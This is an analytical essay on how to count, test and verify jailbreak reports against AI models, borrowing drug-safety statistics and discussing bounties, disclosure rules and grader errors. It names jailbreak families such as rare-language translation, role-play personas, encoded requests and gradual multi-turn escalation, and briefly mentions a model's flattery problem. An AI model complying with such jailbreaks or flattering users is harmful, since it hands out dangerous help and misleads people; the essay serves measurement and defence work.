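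The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) suggests merging two terms as synonyms if someone reporting a single patient, without a specialist's assessment, could not reasonably be expected to choose between them. The same test would work for jailbreaks. If an ordinary user can't tell a "role-play" jailbreak from a "fictional persona" jailbreak, analysts should count them together.

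Poor categories can hide a trend completely. When Dai and colleagues used themes that their software had learned from the first 16 weeks of Reddit posts, the therapy test never raised an alert, whatever its start date. The early theme didn't closely match how people later wrote about therapy. Jailbreak techniques also change, so a fixed list of categories would have the same problem.

### How to spot an unusual share of reports

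Once the reports have codes, analysts can look for disproportionality, meaning that one kind of failure makes up an unusually large share of one product's reports. In an invented example, a developer has received 1,000 reports about several versions of a model and wants to know whether version B has a particular problem.

| | Reports of this failure | Reports of other failures | All reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
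| Version B | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| All other versions | 40 | 760 | 800 |

The failure accounts for 15% of the reports about version B (30 of 200) and 5% of those about the other versions (40 of 800). The proportional reporting ratio is the first share divided by the second, or 3.0 here. If version B had the same mix of reports as the others, the developer would expect about 10 reports of this failure, but it received 30.

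Chance could account for some of the difference. Analysts usually calculate the uncertainty on the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is √(1/30 − 1/200 + 1/40 − 1/800), or about 0.23. That gives a 95% interval for the ratio of about 1.9 to 4.7. Version B would easily meet the criteria in one European Medicines Agency study, which counted a drug-reaction pair as a signal if the lower end of this interval was above 1 and there were at least three reports.

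The reporting odds ratio uses the same four numbers. It divides the odds that a report about version B concerns this failure (30 to 170) by the odds for the other versions (40 to 760). The result is about 3.4, with a 95% interval of about 2.0 to 5.5. In *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio*, Rothman, Lanes and Sacks (2004) argued for using the odds ratio instead.

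One advantage of the odds ratio is that rearranging it makes the main assumption visible. It equals 30/40 divided by 170/760. The second fraction compares the number of reports of *other* failures in the two groups and serves as a proxy for their relative use. If those other failures are equally common per conversation on every version, and any difference in people's willingness to report applies equally to all failures, the odds ratio estimates how much more often this failure occurs on version B.

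But the other failures may not be equally common. Suppose version B handled 10 million conversations and the other versions together handled another 10 million. Version B then received 3 reports of this failure per million conversations, against 4 for the others. For all other failures, it received 17 per million against 76. Version B had fewer reports of both kinds but still produced a signal, because the developer had reduced the other failures even more. The ratio of 3.0 describes the mix of reports about version B, not how often it fails per conversation.

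In medicine, the ratios do carry some information about risk. The European Medicines Agency cites research in which they correlated with relative risks from epidemiological studies. It also notes that the choice of ratio matters less than the thresholds an analyst sets. Low thresholds overwhelm staff with false alarms, and high ones delay or prevent the discovery of real reactions.

One heavily reported failure can also mask another. If version B developed a flattery problem like GPT-4o's and 800 people reported it, the 30 reports in the table would make up only 3% of the 1,000 total. The proportional ratio would fall from 3.0 to 0.6, and the signal would disappear even though the original failure had not changed. An analyst who noticed the surge could exclude the flattery reports and recalculate.

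Splitting the data can help too. In large international drug databases, analyzing groups such as age bands or regions separately uncovered more real reactions and produced a smaller share of false signals. The European Medicines Agency warns that the benefit may not be the same in small databases. Any collection of jailbreak reports would probably be small for some time, especially after analysts divided it by model version.

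### When there are only a few reports

Most comparisons in a reporting database involve very small numbers. Li and Zhao found that about 40% of the adverse events in VAERS had never been reported with one common flu vaccine. This problem would be worse for AI developers, since they may replace a model before many reports about it come in.

Small numbers produce extreme ratios. If an analyst expects 0.1 reports of a failure and one arrives, the ratio is 10. Oracle's *Signal detection methods* notes that neither the proportional ratio nor the odds ratio shows how uncertain it is, so analysts need another statistic for that.

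Bayesian shrinkage deals with this by starting from the belief that most ratios are close to 1 and updating it with the reports. In a simple version, the analyst adds the same small constant to the observed and expected counts before dividing. With a constant of 0.5, the single report gives 1.5/0.6, so the ratio falls from 10 to 2.5. Version B's ratio barely moves, from 3.0 to 2.9 (30.5/10.5), because 30 reports outweigh the starting belief. A larger constant pulls every ratio closer to 1. More elaborate methods estimate the starting belief from the database.

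Shrinkage reduces false alarms, but it then takes more reports for a real failure to stand out. A delay of a few weeks may be tolerable for a drug that stays on the market for decades, but if a model version lasts two months, the developer might withdraw it before the signal appears.

### A test for reports that keep arriving

An analyst who recalculates an ordinary 95% interval every morning will eventually get a false alarm by chance. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks at the data. The test is designed to find groups of people whom a system harms more than others, and it uses each group's share of the whole population, which the reporting ratios lack.

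The test checks whether a group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of the population, where β is a threshold the analyst chooses. A group that makes up 20% of users and accounts for 35% of reports has 1.75 times its expected share of reports.

That excess could mean that the group suffers more harm or that its members report more readily. To separate the two, the researchers assume that the ratio of reports to actual harms is at most b times as high in the group as in the whole population. The group's over-representation equals its relative risk multiplied by its relative tendency to report, so its relative risk must be at least β/b. If β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, which means that group members experience harm at least 40% more often than the population average.

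One form of the test works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with an imaginary stake and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from the group. The analyst sets the odds so that the stake grows on average only if the group's share of reports exceeds the limit, and raises an alarm once the stake has grown by a set multiple. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the chance of any false alarm, that multiple is 290. The 10% limit holds however often the analyst looks, provided the reports fit the statistical model. But it covers only false alarms about a group's share of *reports*. Whether that share reflects real harm still depends on b.

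The researchers tried the test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They replayed the VAERS reports in the order they arrived and divided recipients into 29 groups by age and sex. With β at 2, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. With a stricter β of 3, the first alarm came after 80 reports, on 5 April.

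These results are impressive because the studies confirming that young men were the worst-affected group came later. But the researchers already knew which side effect to examine. They suggest that an analyst working at the time could have identified it from the case studies doctors published in early 2021. They also had to estimate the size of each group by multiplying the vaccination shares for age and sex, because the official data did not break down vaccinations by both at once.

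Their second experiment used US mortgage applications from 2019. They defined harm as refusing a loan to someone with a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and they compared 115 groups by race, sex and age. No complaints existed, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. In the first, refused applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain. In the second, every refused applicant complained. In the third, those with the worst finances were the most likely to complain, although their refusals were the easiest to justify.

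With β at 1.2, the betting test needed an average of 638 reports to raise its first alarm under the first pattern and 403 under the third. The groups it flagged had average relative risks of 1.70 and 1.65, so the disparities were real. Increasing β to 1.8 raised these averages to about 16,400 and 4,600 reports. In one of the 100 runs under the first pattern, the test raised no alarm within 40,000 reports.

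Because Dai and colleagues had simulated the complaints, they could also calculate how much reporting really varied. The highest value of b was 1.4 under the first pattern, 2.3 under the second and 2.7 under the third. With β at 1.2, even a b of 1.4 guarantees a relative risk of only 0.86, which is no evidence of extra harm. The betting test therefore did better than the formula guaranteed. A quicker, approximate test did worse. With β at 1.6 and the third pattern, the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of just 1.05, so a poor guess about who complains can lead investigators to a group that has suffered almost no extra harm.

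### Using the test on model versions

The same arithmetic could apply to versions of a model, with conversations in place of people, though this extension is proposed here and Dai and colleagues did not test it. If version B handled 20% of conversations but received 35% of the reports of a certain failure, it would have 1.75 times its expected share of reports. If people filed at most 1.25 times as many reports per failure on version B as on average, the failure would be at least 1.4 times as common on version B as on average.

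Only the developer knows each version's share of use. An outside body could run the test if the developer published those shares as percentages, which would reveal much less about its business than total traffic would. Without the percentages, outsiders have only the reporting ratios, which can wrongly flag a version that has improved.

The test also needs several versions in use at once, but OpenAI moved GPT-4o's users to the April update within two days. When one version handles all the traffic, it also receives all the new reports, so comparing shares can't reveal a problem. The developer would then have to compare reports from before and after the change. The monitoring method in the Reddit study suits that comparison better, since Dai and colleagues designed it to let analysts restart the tests whenever a company releases a new model.

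### Jailbreakers are not patients

All of these methods come from settings in which people report harm they did not seek, such as myocarditis. Jailbreakers, by contrast, seek out failures, often compete to find them first, and may try hundreds of prompts before posting the one that worked.

The number of jailbreaks found depends on how many attacks people attempt, and ordinary traffic is a poor guide to that. Attackers also concentrate on new releases, as they did with Fable 5 on its first day. Suppose the newest version attracts five times as many reports per failure as the average. With β at 1.75, the guaranteed relative risk falls to 0.35, and the test can no longer show that the new version is worse.

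Jailbreak reports also depend on one another. Thousands of people can learn a jailbreak from a single post, whereas myocarditis doesn't spread from one patient to the next. The basic sequential test assumes that reports are independent, although the researchers say analysts can relax this assumption. Some reporters may also lie. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people could try to game a reporting system, and compare the risk to review bombing, in which crowds flood a product's page with hostile ratings.

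Drug safety offers a partial answer, because regulators also collect reports about deliberate misuse of medicines. The European Medicines Agency lists abuse, misuse and overdose among the observations a case report can describe. Its signal detection guideline gives a "developing culture of abuse" as one reason to monitor changes in how often people report a product. A rise in reports caused by abuse reflects people's behaviour more than the drug's chemistry, but regulators still need to know about it. Similarly, a sudden increase in reports of one type of jailbreak can warn a developer that attackers have started using it.

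Developers could also separate attackers' reports from those of ordinary users. Complaints about flattery, encouragement of delusions or needless refusals come mostly from people who did not want the failure, so drug-safety methods suit them fairly well. For jailbreaks, a developer would do better to count attempts. A bug-bounty programme could ask participants to log every prompt, including failed jailbreaks, and use the total as the denominator for the success rate.

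Some jailbreaks are too serious to leave untested until more reports arrive. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 was a single report, so a rule that required three would have excluded it. Dai and colleagues accept that not every problem is statistical, and the European guideline likewise has separate methods for serious events and for a set of designated medical events. If engineers receive one credible account of a universal jailbreak that unlocks help with weapons, they should test it that day. Counting can help them decide which of the many vaguer reports to test next.

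## The case for believing only repeated tests

Under the most sceptical of the four positions, a jailbreak report is a lead, and only a controlled repeat counts as evidence. In a controlled repeat, a tester makes the same request many times under recorded conditions, grades the responses by a rule chosen beforehand, and compares the results with those for the same request without the jailbreak.

Sceptics insist on repeated tests because people who post jailbreaks choose which results to show. Collecting a thousand posts doesn't help if every poster left out their failed attempts.

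### Two days at DEF CON

The fullest trial of this standard took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They prepared 200 reports, and the organisers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

A panel from OLMo's safety programme judged the reports by three criteria: whether the failure mattered (significance), whether the data supported the claim (evidence), and whether the participant had shown behaviour that contradicted the developer's documentation for OLMo (consistency). The organisers had deliberately made that documentation too ambitious, which gave participants many claims to contradict.

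Each report was in effect a small scientific paper, and the panel couldn't fully review all 200. It ran quick checks first and went further only with reports that passed them. It rejected most reports at the first stage. The most common reason for rejection was that the participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure rather than a systematic flaw.

The event's software recorded every prompt and every response, so nobody could submit three failures and leave out forty refusals. Spot checks of these logs, which would have been impossible with screenshots, exposed several submissions whose arguments didn't match their data.

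On the first day, many participants sent in single prompts that had produced one harmful answer. In response, the panel set two payments, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a demonstration of systematic failure. But people could mass-produce single-prompt jailbreaks, so by the end of the day the panel was paying only the $500, for jailbreaks that showed a more general failure.

One participant, whom McGregor and colleagues call the "security engineer", found both the early rejections and the later cut-off frustrating. After several discussions with the panel, he learned to build systematic demonstrations. He won $2,350, including two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work.

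His case suggests that a skilled newcomer can learn to produce this kind of evidence in two days, at least with experts' help. The exercise gives weaker support for the claim that the standard separates real flaws from chance failures, because McGregor and colleagues report no later tests of the rejected submissions. The judges also worked for the model's safety programme and changed the rules halfway through.

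### What a repeat has to fix

Complete logs stop people from hiding failures, but a tester also has to decide on the request, settings, number of attempts, grading rule and control before starting.

A jailbreak test must use requests that the model ought to refuse, because a jailbreak that gets answers to other requests has bypassed very little. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier jailbreak evaluation and found that some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, only one clearly called for an answer that would break OpenAI's policy.

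The settings include the system prompt and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The number of attempts matters even more. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 2% chance per attempt, the chance is about 18% over ten attempts and 87% over a hundred. Two researchers could therefore test the same jailbreak honestly and publish success rates of 2% and 87%, if one counted single attempts and the other counted any success in a hundred.

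Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of two jailbreak methods in which one had 392 chances at each request and the other had one. The first had a reported success rate of 89% and the second 31%. The researchers liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

The formula also assumes that every request has the same chance of success, but an average can hide large differences between requests. A jailbreak with an average success rate of 2% might have a 2% chance on every request, or it might always work on one request in fifty and never on the rest. After a hundred attempts at each request, the first kind would have succeeded at least once on about 87% of requests, and the second on 2%. Testers should therefore publish the results for each request as well as the average.

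The control is the original request without the jailbreak, tried as many times as the jailbroken version. Testers often omit it or try it only once, although it can change the conclusion. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 original requests to Llama 2, an older open model, 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the earlier evaluation, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on that model, and many of the others scored below 60%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the two studies used different graders and some of the requests were harmless. Still, several of the jailbreaks may have worked no better than repeating the original request.

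Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar control at an ordinary temperature. They put 50 harmful requests to a small version of Llama 2, 100 times each, without a jailbreak. One automated grader found at least one success for half of the requests, and one of the researchers, reading the answers informally, put the figure at about 42%. Current products with separate safety classifiers may well resist such requests better. But without a control, a screenshot of a harmful answer doesn't show that the jailbreak caused it.

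### How much a few attempts can prove

A success rate from a small test needs a range around it. The usual textbook range, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable near zero. With two successes in 100 attempts, its lower end is negative. With no successes, it shrinks to a single point at 0%, even though the jailbreak might still work occasionally.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on AI coding agents, defines its two ends as the values of *p* that solve (*p̂* − *p*)² = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Here *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In other words, the interval keeps every true rate that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors. Solving the equation gives

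[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

| Successes | Attempts | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3 | 0% | 0% to 56% |
| 5 | 10 | 50% | 24% to 76% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 2 | 100 | 2% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 2% | 1.3% to 3.1% |

Three refusals in three attempts therefore rule out very little. Strong claims about fixes need far more attempts. A tester needs 381 attempts with no successes to bring the upper end of the interval below 1%. When Anthropic announced that its new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time, it did not give the number of attempts.

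Reliability thresholds have the same problem. OpenAI's public safety bounty (2026) covers attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's AI agent, but only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. An attack that succeeded five times in ten would appear to pass, but its true success rate could easily be 30%. A high threshold makes some sense for these attacks because the attacker may get only one chance, when the agent reads the text. It would suit jailbreaks poorly because a jailbreaker can try again.

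The interval also depends on attempts being independent and equally likely to succeed, and *Cortex* warns that it becomes less reliable when they aren't. Someone who rewrites a prompt after each refusal and succeeds on the fortieth version has not run forty independent trials. *Cortex* counts such an adaptive attack as one trial with a fixed budget.

### Jailbreaks that shrank on inspection

All these calculations assume that somebody knows which attempts succeeded, which was often untrue in early jailbreak research. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. The original paper had printed the opening of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. When Souly and colleagues looked at complete answers, they found them mostly vacuous or incoherent.

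Many researchers had counted any answer without an explicit refusal as a success. Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 responses and compared the median ratings with those of automated graders. On a scale from 0 to 1, a simple search for refusal phrases overrated the responses by 0.48 on average. Their own grader, StrongREJECT, scores refusals as zero and other answers by how specific and convincing they are. It overrated responses by only about 0.01.

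They then tested 37 jailbreaks on three models, and most scored well below their published success rates. One reason is that jailbreaks can make a model less capable. The techniques that best overcame refusals also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on ordinary multiple-choice questions and to produce poorer answers from a model that had no safety training to bypass. But an attacker who could pick the best of the 37 for each request would have got a nearly perfect score on all three models, so the lower individual scores don't show that the models were safe.

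Two years later, the choice of grader could still reverse a result. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight types of jailbreak on three small open models. Translation into rarely used languages ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when they graded answers by searching for refusal phrases. It ranked last, with 2.7%, when a language model graded them using StrongREJECT's criteria. For one model, 31 of the 50 answers they checked only translated the request back into English.

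Other published results have held up better. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reproduced 30 attacks under settings matched to the original papers. Their success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average and by 20 at most. Some were higher and others lower, so the overall average was only 0.26 points above the published one. But Fang and colleagues also kept each paper's definition of success, so if the original researchers had counted useless answers as successes, the reproduction would too.

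### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose a jailbreak succeeds 2% of the time, and an automated grader catches 90% of the successes but also counts 5% of the failures as successes. The measured rate will average 0.90 × 2% + 0.05 × 98%, or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. When real successes are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real successes.

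The error grows if the tester counts a request as broken after a single success. If the model refuses all 100 attempts and the grader's mistakes are independent, the grader still has a 99.4% chance of reporting at least one success.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction from medical screening. The tester subtracts the grader's false-alarm rate from the measured rate, then divides by the grader's catch rate minus its false-alarm rate. Here that gives (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), which is 2% again. People have to grade a sample of responses to estimate the two error rates, and the final interval should be wider to reflect the uncertainty in those estimates. Lee and colleagues needed about 200 human-checked examples to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points with a much worse grader, which missed 10% of positives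 and accepted 30% of negatives.

The tester can't safely reuse those error rates for another model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which an attack breaks each of two systems half the time and a grader is 80% accurate on both. Because the grader makes different kinds of mistake on each system, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers justify any calibration they share between models, and warns that even a small remaining bias can put the wrong model ahead when two are nearly tied.

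Real graders can be much less accurate than this. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited four automated graders against 6,642 human labels and found that their average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. The graders would probably be more accurate on ordinary output, because the audit included only responses that another automated grader had already marked as harmful. But responses marked as harmful are the ones that headline success rates count as successes.

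Human checks are a better remedy than asking the grader several times. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, found that success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. They treat the difference as exaggeration in the single-verdict figure. But requiring ten in a row also throws out real successes. A response that the grader flags 95% of the time would pass only about 60% of the time. The decline disappeared when they removed the randomness from the grader, but a consistent grader can still make the same mistake every time.

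### What 0DIN's retests show

0DIN counts working jailbreaks by retesting old ones on new models. Its *Reports* page describes a catalogue in which each entry covers one disclosed jailbreak or weakness, with test scores and the affected models. The count fell from 130 on Opus 4.7 to 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, which Hall took as a sign that Anthropic's models were becoming measurably harder to break.

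That may be right, but the drop is weak evidence for it. The last test was incomplete, and Hall does not say how many jailbreaks 0DIN tried on any of the three models, or how many times it tried each one. Eleven successes would be a 22% success rate out of 50, but only 2.2% out of 500. Fable 5 also passed sensitive requests to Opus 4.8, so the count depends on how 0DIN treated answers from the weaker model.

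The catalogue is biased towards the past. A jailbreak gets into it by working on an existing system, and developers can then train the next model to resist it. The count could fall with every release even if each new model were just as easy to break with a new technique. To test that, 0DIN would have to give skilled attackers the same amount of time to invent new jailbreaks for each model, and also try a fixed list of old jailbreaks the same number of times on each.

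0DIN also sells testing, and Hall's post advertises its scanner. This is a reason to be careful with his prediction that the count for Fable 5 was "bound to climb", because a customer who believes that every model still has undiscovered jailbreaks has more reason to buy a scanner. It is a weaker reason to doubt the decline, which makes Anthropic look good.

### Early warnings and unequal access

Developers who ignored everything except repeated tests would miss some real problems. While reviewing the DEF CON reports, the panel discovered that OLMo's safety classifier was set up more permissively than they had expected. When the classifier flagged a request, the system asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal. Participants didn't know this, and few could have proved it from outside, but their jailbreaks led the panel to examine the setup.

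A single successful jailbreak also proves that the system can fail in this way, provided the output is genuine. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such an "existence proof" from their criticism, which concerns success rates and comparisons between them. This distinction is sensible because one credible example is enough to justify an investigation, and sometimes a temporary restriction, but not a claim that one model is safer than another or that a fix works.

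A failed repeat also doesn't prove that the original report was false. The tester may have made too few attempts, or the developer may have changed the system in the meantime, which is a reason to repeat the same test on several dates. Small changes to the jailbreak can also affect the result. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, for two families of attack, other variants succeeded on requests where the most successful variant failed. If a developer blocks only the reported version, other variants could still work on those requests.

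Running the attempts can cost little. In 2024, Souly and colleagues could run and grade a dozen jailbreaks on 313 requests in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar, using a small commercial model. Human ratings cost far more, at $2,500 for 1,361 responses.

Access to commercial models is a harder problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left them out partly because sending them harmful material often led to account suspensions. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks and leaves them to occasional private campaigns. Researchers had to apply to join one of these, the *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), and OpenAI sought people with experience in security, AI testing, or chemical and biological risk. There are good reasons to control who practises extracting weapons advice, but as a result much of the public research on repeat testing uses small open models, while the most consequential reports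 concern commercial products.

It would be fairest for the finder to supply the lead and whoever has access to run the repeats. DEF CON came close to this. Most of the reports the panel eventually accepted came through a simple web page that logged everything automatically, not through the programming interface the organisers had wanted people to use. A developer could give approved outsiders a similar page that runs each prompt 100 times with the jailbreak and 100 times without it, and saves every answer.

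McGregor and colleagues also recommend some reward for single examples, with limits to stop people from mass-producing them. They believe the security engineer would not have won his larger awards without the early $50 payments.

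## The case for handling reports inside the companies

People who would leave jailbreak reports to the AI companies argue from the fact that a developer can check things an outsider can't. An outsider can repeat a jailbreak many times and still not know what happened in the conversation that somebody posted. If the developer has kept the logs, it can see whether the exchange took place, how many refusals came before the success, and whether other accounts have tried the same thing. It may also still have the old version of the model that gave the answer, and it knows how many conversations that version handled.

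Developers can also find causes of a jailbreak that don't show in the model's output. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that bugs in the software around a model could work as jailbreaks. In a screenshot, such a bug would look the same as a weak safety classifier. Because the researchers all work at Anthropic, they could also measure how often a new defence would flag ordinary users' requests, which an outside tester could only guess at. They ran their latest classifiers in the background on a month of real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the classifiers flagged 0.05% of them.

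Secrecy matters too, because anyone can use a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want much more disclosure, agree that nobody should post a powerful one on social media before there is a fix. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram teaches its members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons and attack plans.

Developers also argue that patching individual jailbreaks is often the wrong response. One of the two critics found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Patching that many one at a time isn't sensible, so it would be better to harden the system against the whole family of attacks.

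### Feedback buttons and log searches

Google has paid researchers more than $430,000 for vulnerabilities in its AI products, but SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that its AI reward programme excludes jailbreaks. Because Google sees jailbreaks as a long-term problem, it asks people to report them through the feedback tools in its products instead.

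A feedback button can send the conversation and the model version along with the complaint, which would solve two of the problems with screenshots. But when Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's tools, they could only mark a response as unsafe or report it as illegal. They found nowhere to describe the method that produced it. The thumbs-down button produced no acknowledgement, and Google states on the legal form that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. These tools may be adequate for reporting one offensive answer, but not for reporting a technique that extracts weapons advice on request.

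Developers can search their logs without waiting for complaints. Anthropic described one way to do this, called Clio, in December 2024. A language model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model then describes each group without the private details. Analysts can then look for patterns without reading individual conversations. In one early use, Clio exposed a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation had looked like a violation. A jailbreak that spreads from a social media post could also show up as a growing group of oddly similar requests. However, Clio drops very small groups to protect privacy, so it would probably miss a jailbreak that one careful attacker used a few times.

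Outsiders cannot check what a company says it found in its logs. Anthropic may well have been right about where Pliny's Fable 5 outputs came from, but it gave the public no way to confirm this. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic had also not confirmed whether the system prompt he published was authentic. In a dispute like this, a developer could let an independent examiner see the relevant log entries without publishing them.

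### Training a defence on one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing one example. The researchers used six families, including requests written in code and conversations that lead the model gradually towards a forbidden topic. For each family, they gave a language model one successful jailbreak and had it attempt 1,000 imitations aimed at other forbidden requests. They then trained a classifier to tell these imitations from harmless prompts.

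Across three models, the retrained classifier reduced the success rate of the same kinds of attack by 99.6% on average, or more than 240-fold. Success rates fell by 93.6%, or more than 15-fold, on a variant of each attack that the classifier had never seen, such as one that used a different code.

Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when Peng and colleagues trained the classifier only on the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time when they used all the imitations. They also had a model write text-matching rules, which are closer to an ordinary patch. The rules worked well against familiar attacks but much worse against the variants, which supports the developers' argument against narrow fixes.

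A developer would face harder conditions than these, because the researchers chose the variants in advance, whereas real attackers would probe the new classifier and adapt. The method also can't prevent the first successful attack. It therefore suits harms that take many exchanges to carry out, and is a poor defence if a single answer could do serious damage.

Ordinary users may have more harmless requests refused than the experiment suggests. Such refusals barely rose in the experiment, but the researchers suspect this was partly because the classifier had trained on requests from the same collection they used to test it. Anthropic had to accept more false alarms to block Amazon's technique.

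Rapid response also weakens Google's reason for keeping jailbreaks out of its reward programme. A developer can't train a defence on an attack it has never seen, so it needs someone to report a first example unless it finds one in its own logs.

### What finders have to sign

Anthropic's main public bounty covers its infrastructure and code. In the May 2026 rules, Anthropic asks people to email jailbreaks to a separate address, with enough detail to reproduce them. It also runs a bounty for universal jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Participants need Anthropic's approval to join and then sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its terms, which forbid participants from disclosing any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent.

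The rules for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 are much more open. Since the model's return in July 2026, anyone has been able to report one without signing an NDA. Finders can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can warn other developers. Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor its main jailbreak channels around the clock. But the programme pays nothing, even though the company has argued that a lack of well-paid legitimate channels could push finders towards the black market.

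Anthropic has published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block, including ransomware and the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss. The classifiers also deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so getting past them is not always serious. Someone who finds a jailbreak can use the list to judge how serious it is before reporting it.

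Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this channel is so open because of the shutdown, not the severity of cyber risk. The timing supports them, as does the fact that Anthropic has not made its CBRN bounty equally open.

OpenAI's channel for biological jailbreaks is also private. In July 2026, OpenAI turned its occasional campaigns into a continuing programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants still have to sign an NDA. An exceptional software vulnerability can earn up to $172,000 with bonuses, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

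A temporary embargo protects the public while a developer works on a fix, but permanent silence afterwards mostly protects the developer's reputation and can leave other companies exposed. Some jailbreaks work on several companies' services, like those in CERT/CC's April 2025 note. Someone who signs an NDA to report one may not know whether the contract allows them to warn the other companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have agreed to share this kind of information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but there are no public figures on how much they share.

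Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower NDA, which would work with or without the independent clearinghouse they also want. It would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but finders could notify governments and other affected developers, and could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. The narrower NDA would keep most of the protection against attackers, so the broader terms are hard to justify on public-safety grounds.

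The companies also decide how serious each report is, and a universal jailbreak is embarrassing for the company that has to confirm it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that finders usually can't see the grading rubrics. Anthropic has published part of its method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which includes instructions for a grading model to check how many expected topics an answer covers and whether it offers concrete steps. But a finder also needs the list of expected topics. When Cunningham and colleagues gave participants old test questions and the rubrics for them, the submissions got better, so greater openness could help the company too.

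Some developers may prefer not to receive reports. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a model's risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence, which gives a company a reason to leave a report unanswered. Barton-Cooper wrote to the address that SpaceXAI's bounty rules gave for problems with models and got an automated reply. Legal caution might explain that reply, but an understaffed inbox would explain it equally well.

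The case for leaving reports to developers is much stronger for some companies than for others, because standards also differ widely between them. In its summer 2026 index, the non-profit Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−.

### What a bounty with no winner proves

Developers often cite bounties that nobody won as evidence that their safeguards work. To test the production system in their January 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues offered participants up to $35,000 for one method that got detailed answers to all eight of their questions about CBRN weapons. An answer counted if it earned at least half the rubric score of an answer from a model without safeguards. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, nobody succeeded on all eight. One attack, which took 30 hours to find, succeeded on more than five.

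If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. If the 198,000 attempts were independent, that upper bound would be about 1 in 66,000.

But an "attempt" here is a single query, and participants had to get answers to eight questions to demonstrate a universal jailbreak. The attempts also aren't independent, because one person may send thousands of small variations on the same unsuccessful idea. Suppose the 198,000 queries tested only 50 separate ideas. Fifty failures give an upper bound of 5.8%, or about 1 in 17, for the chance that the next idea works. That is almost 4,000 times the first figure, and it holds only if the next attacker's ideas are no better than the earlier ones.

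A success rate per attempt also does not measure the main danger, which is that after one person finds a reliable universal jailbreak, everyone who copies it may succeed almost every time.

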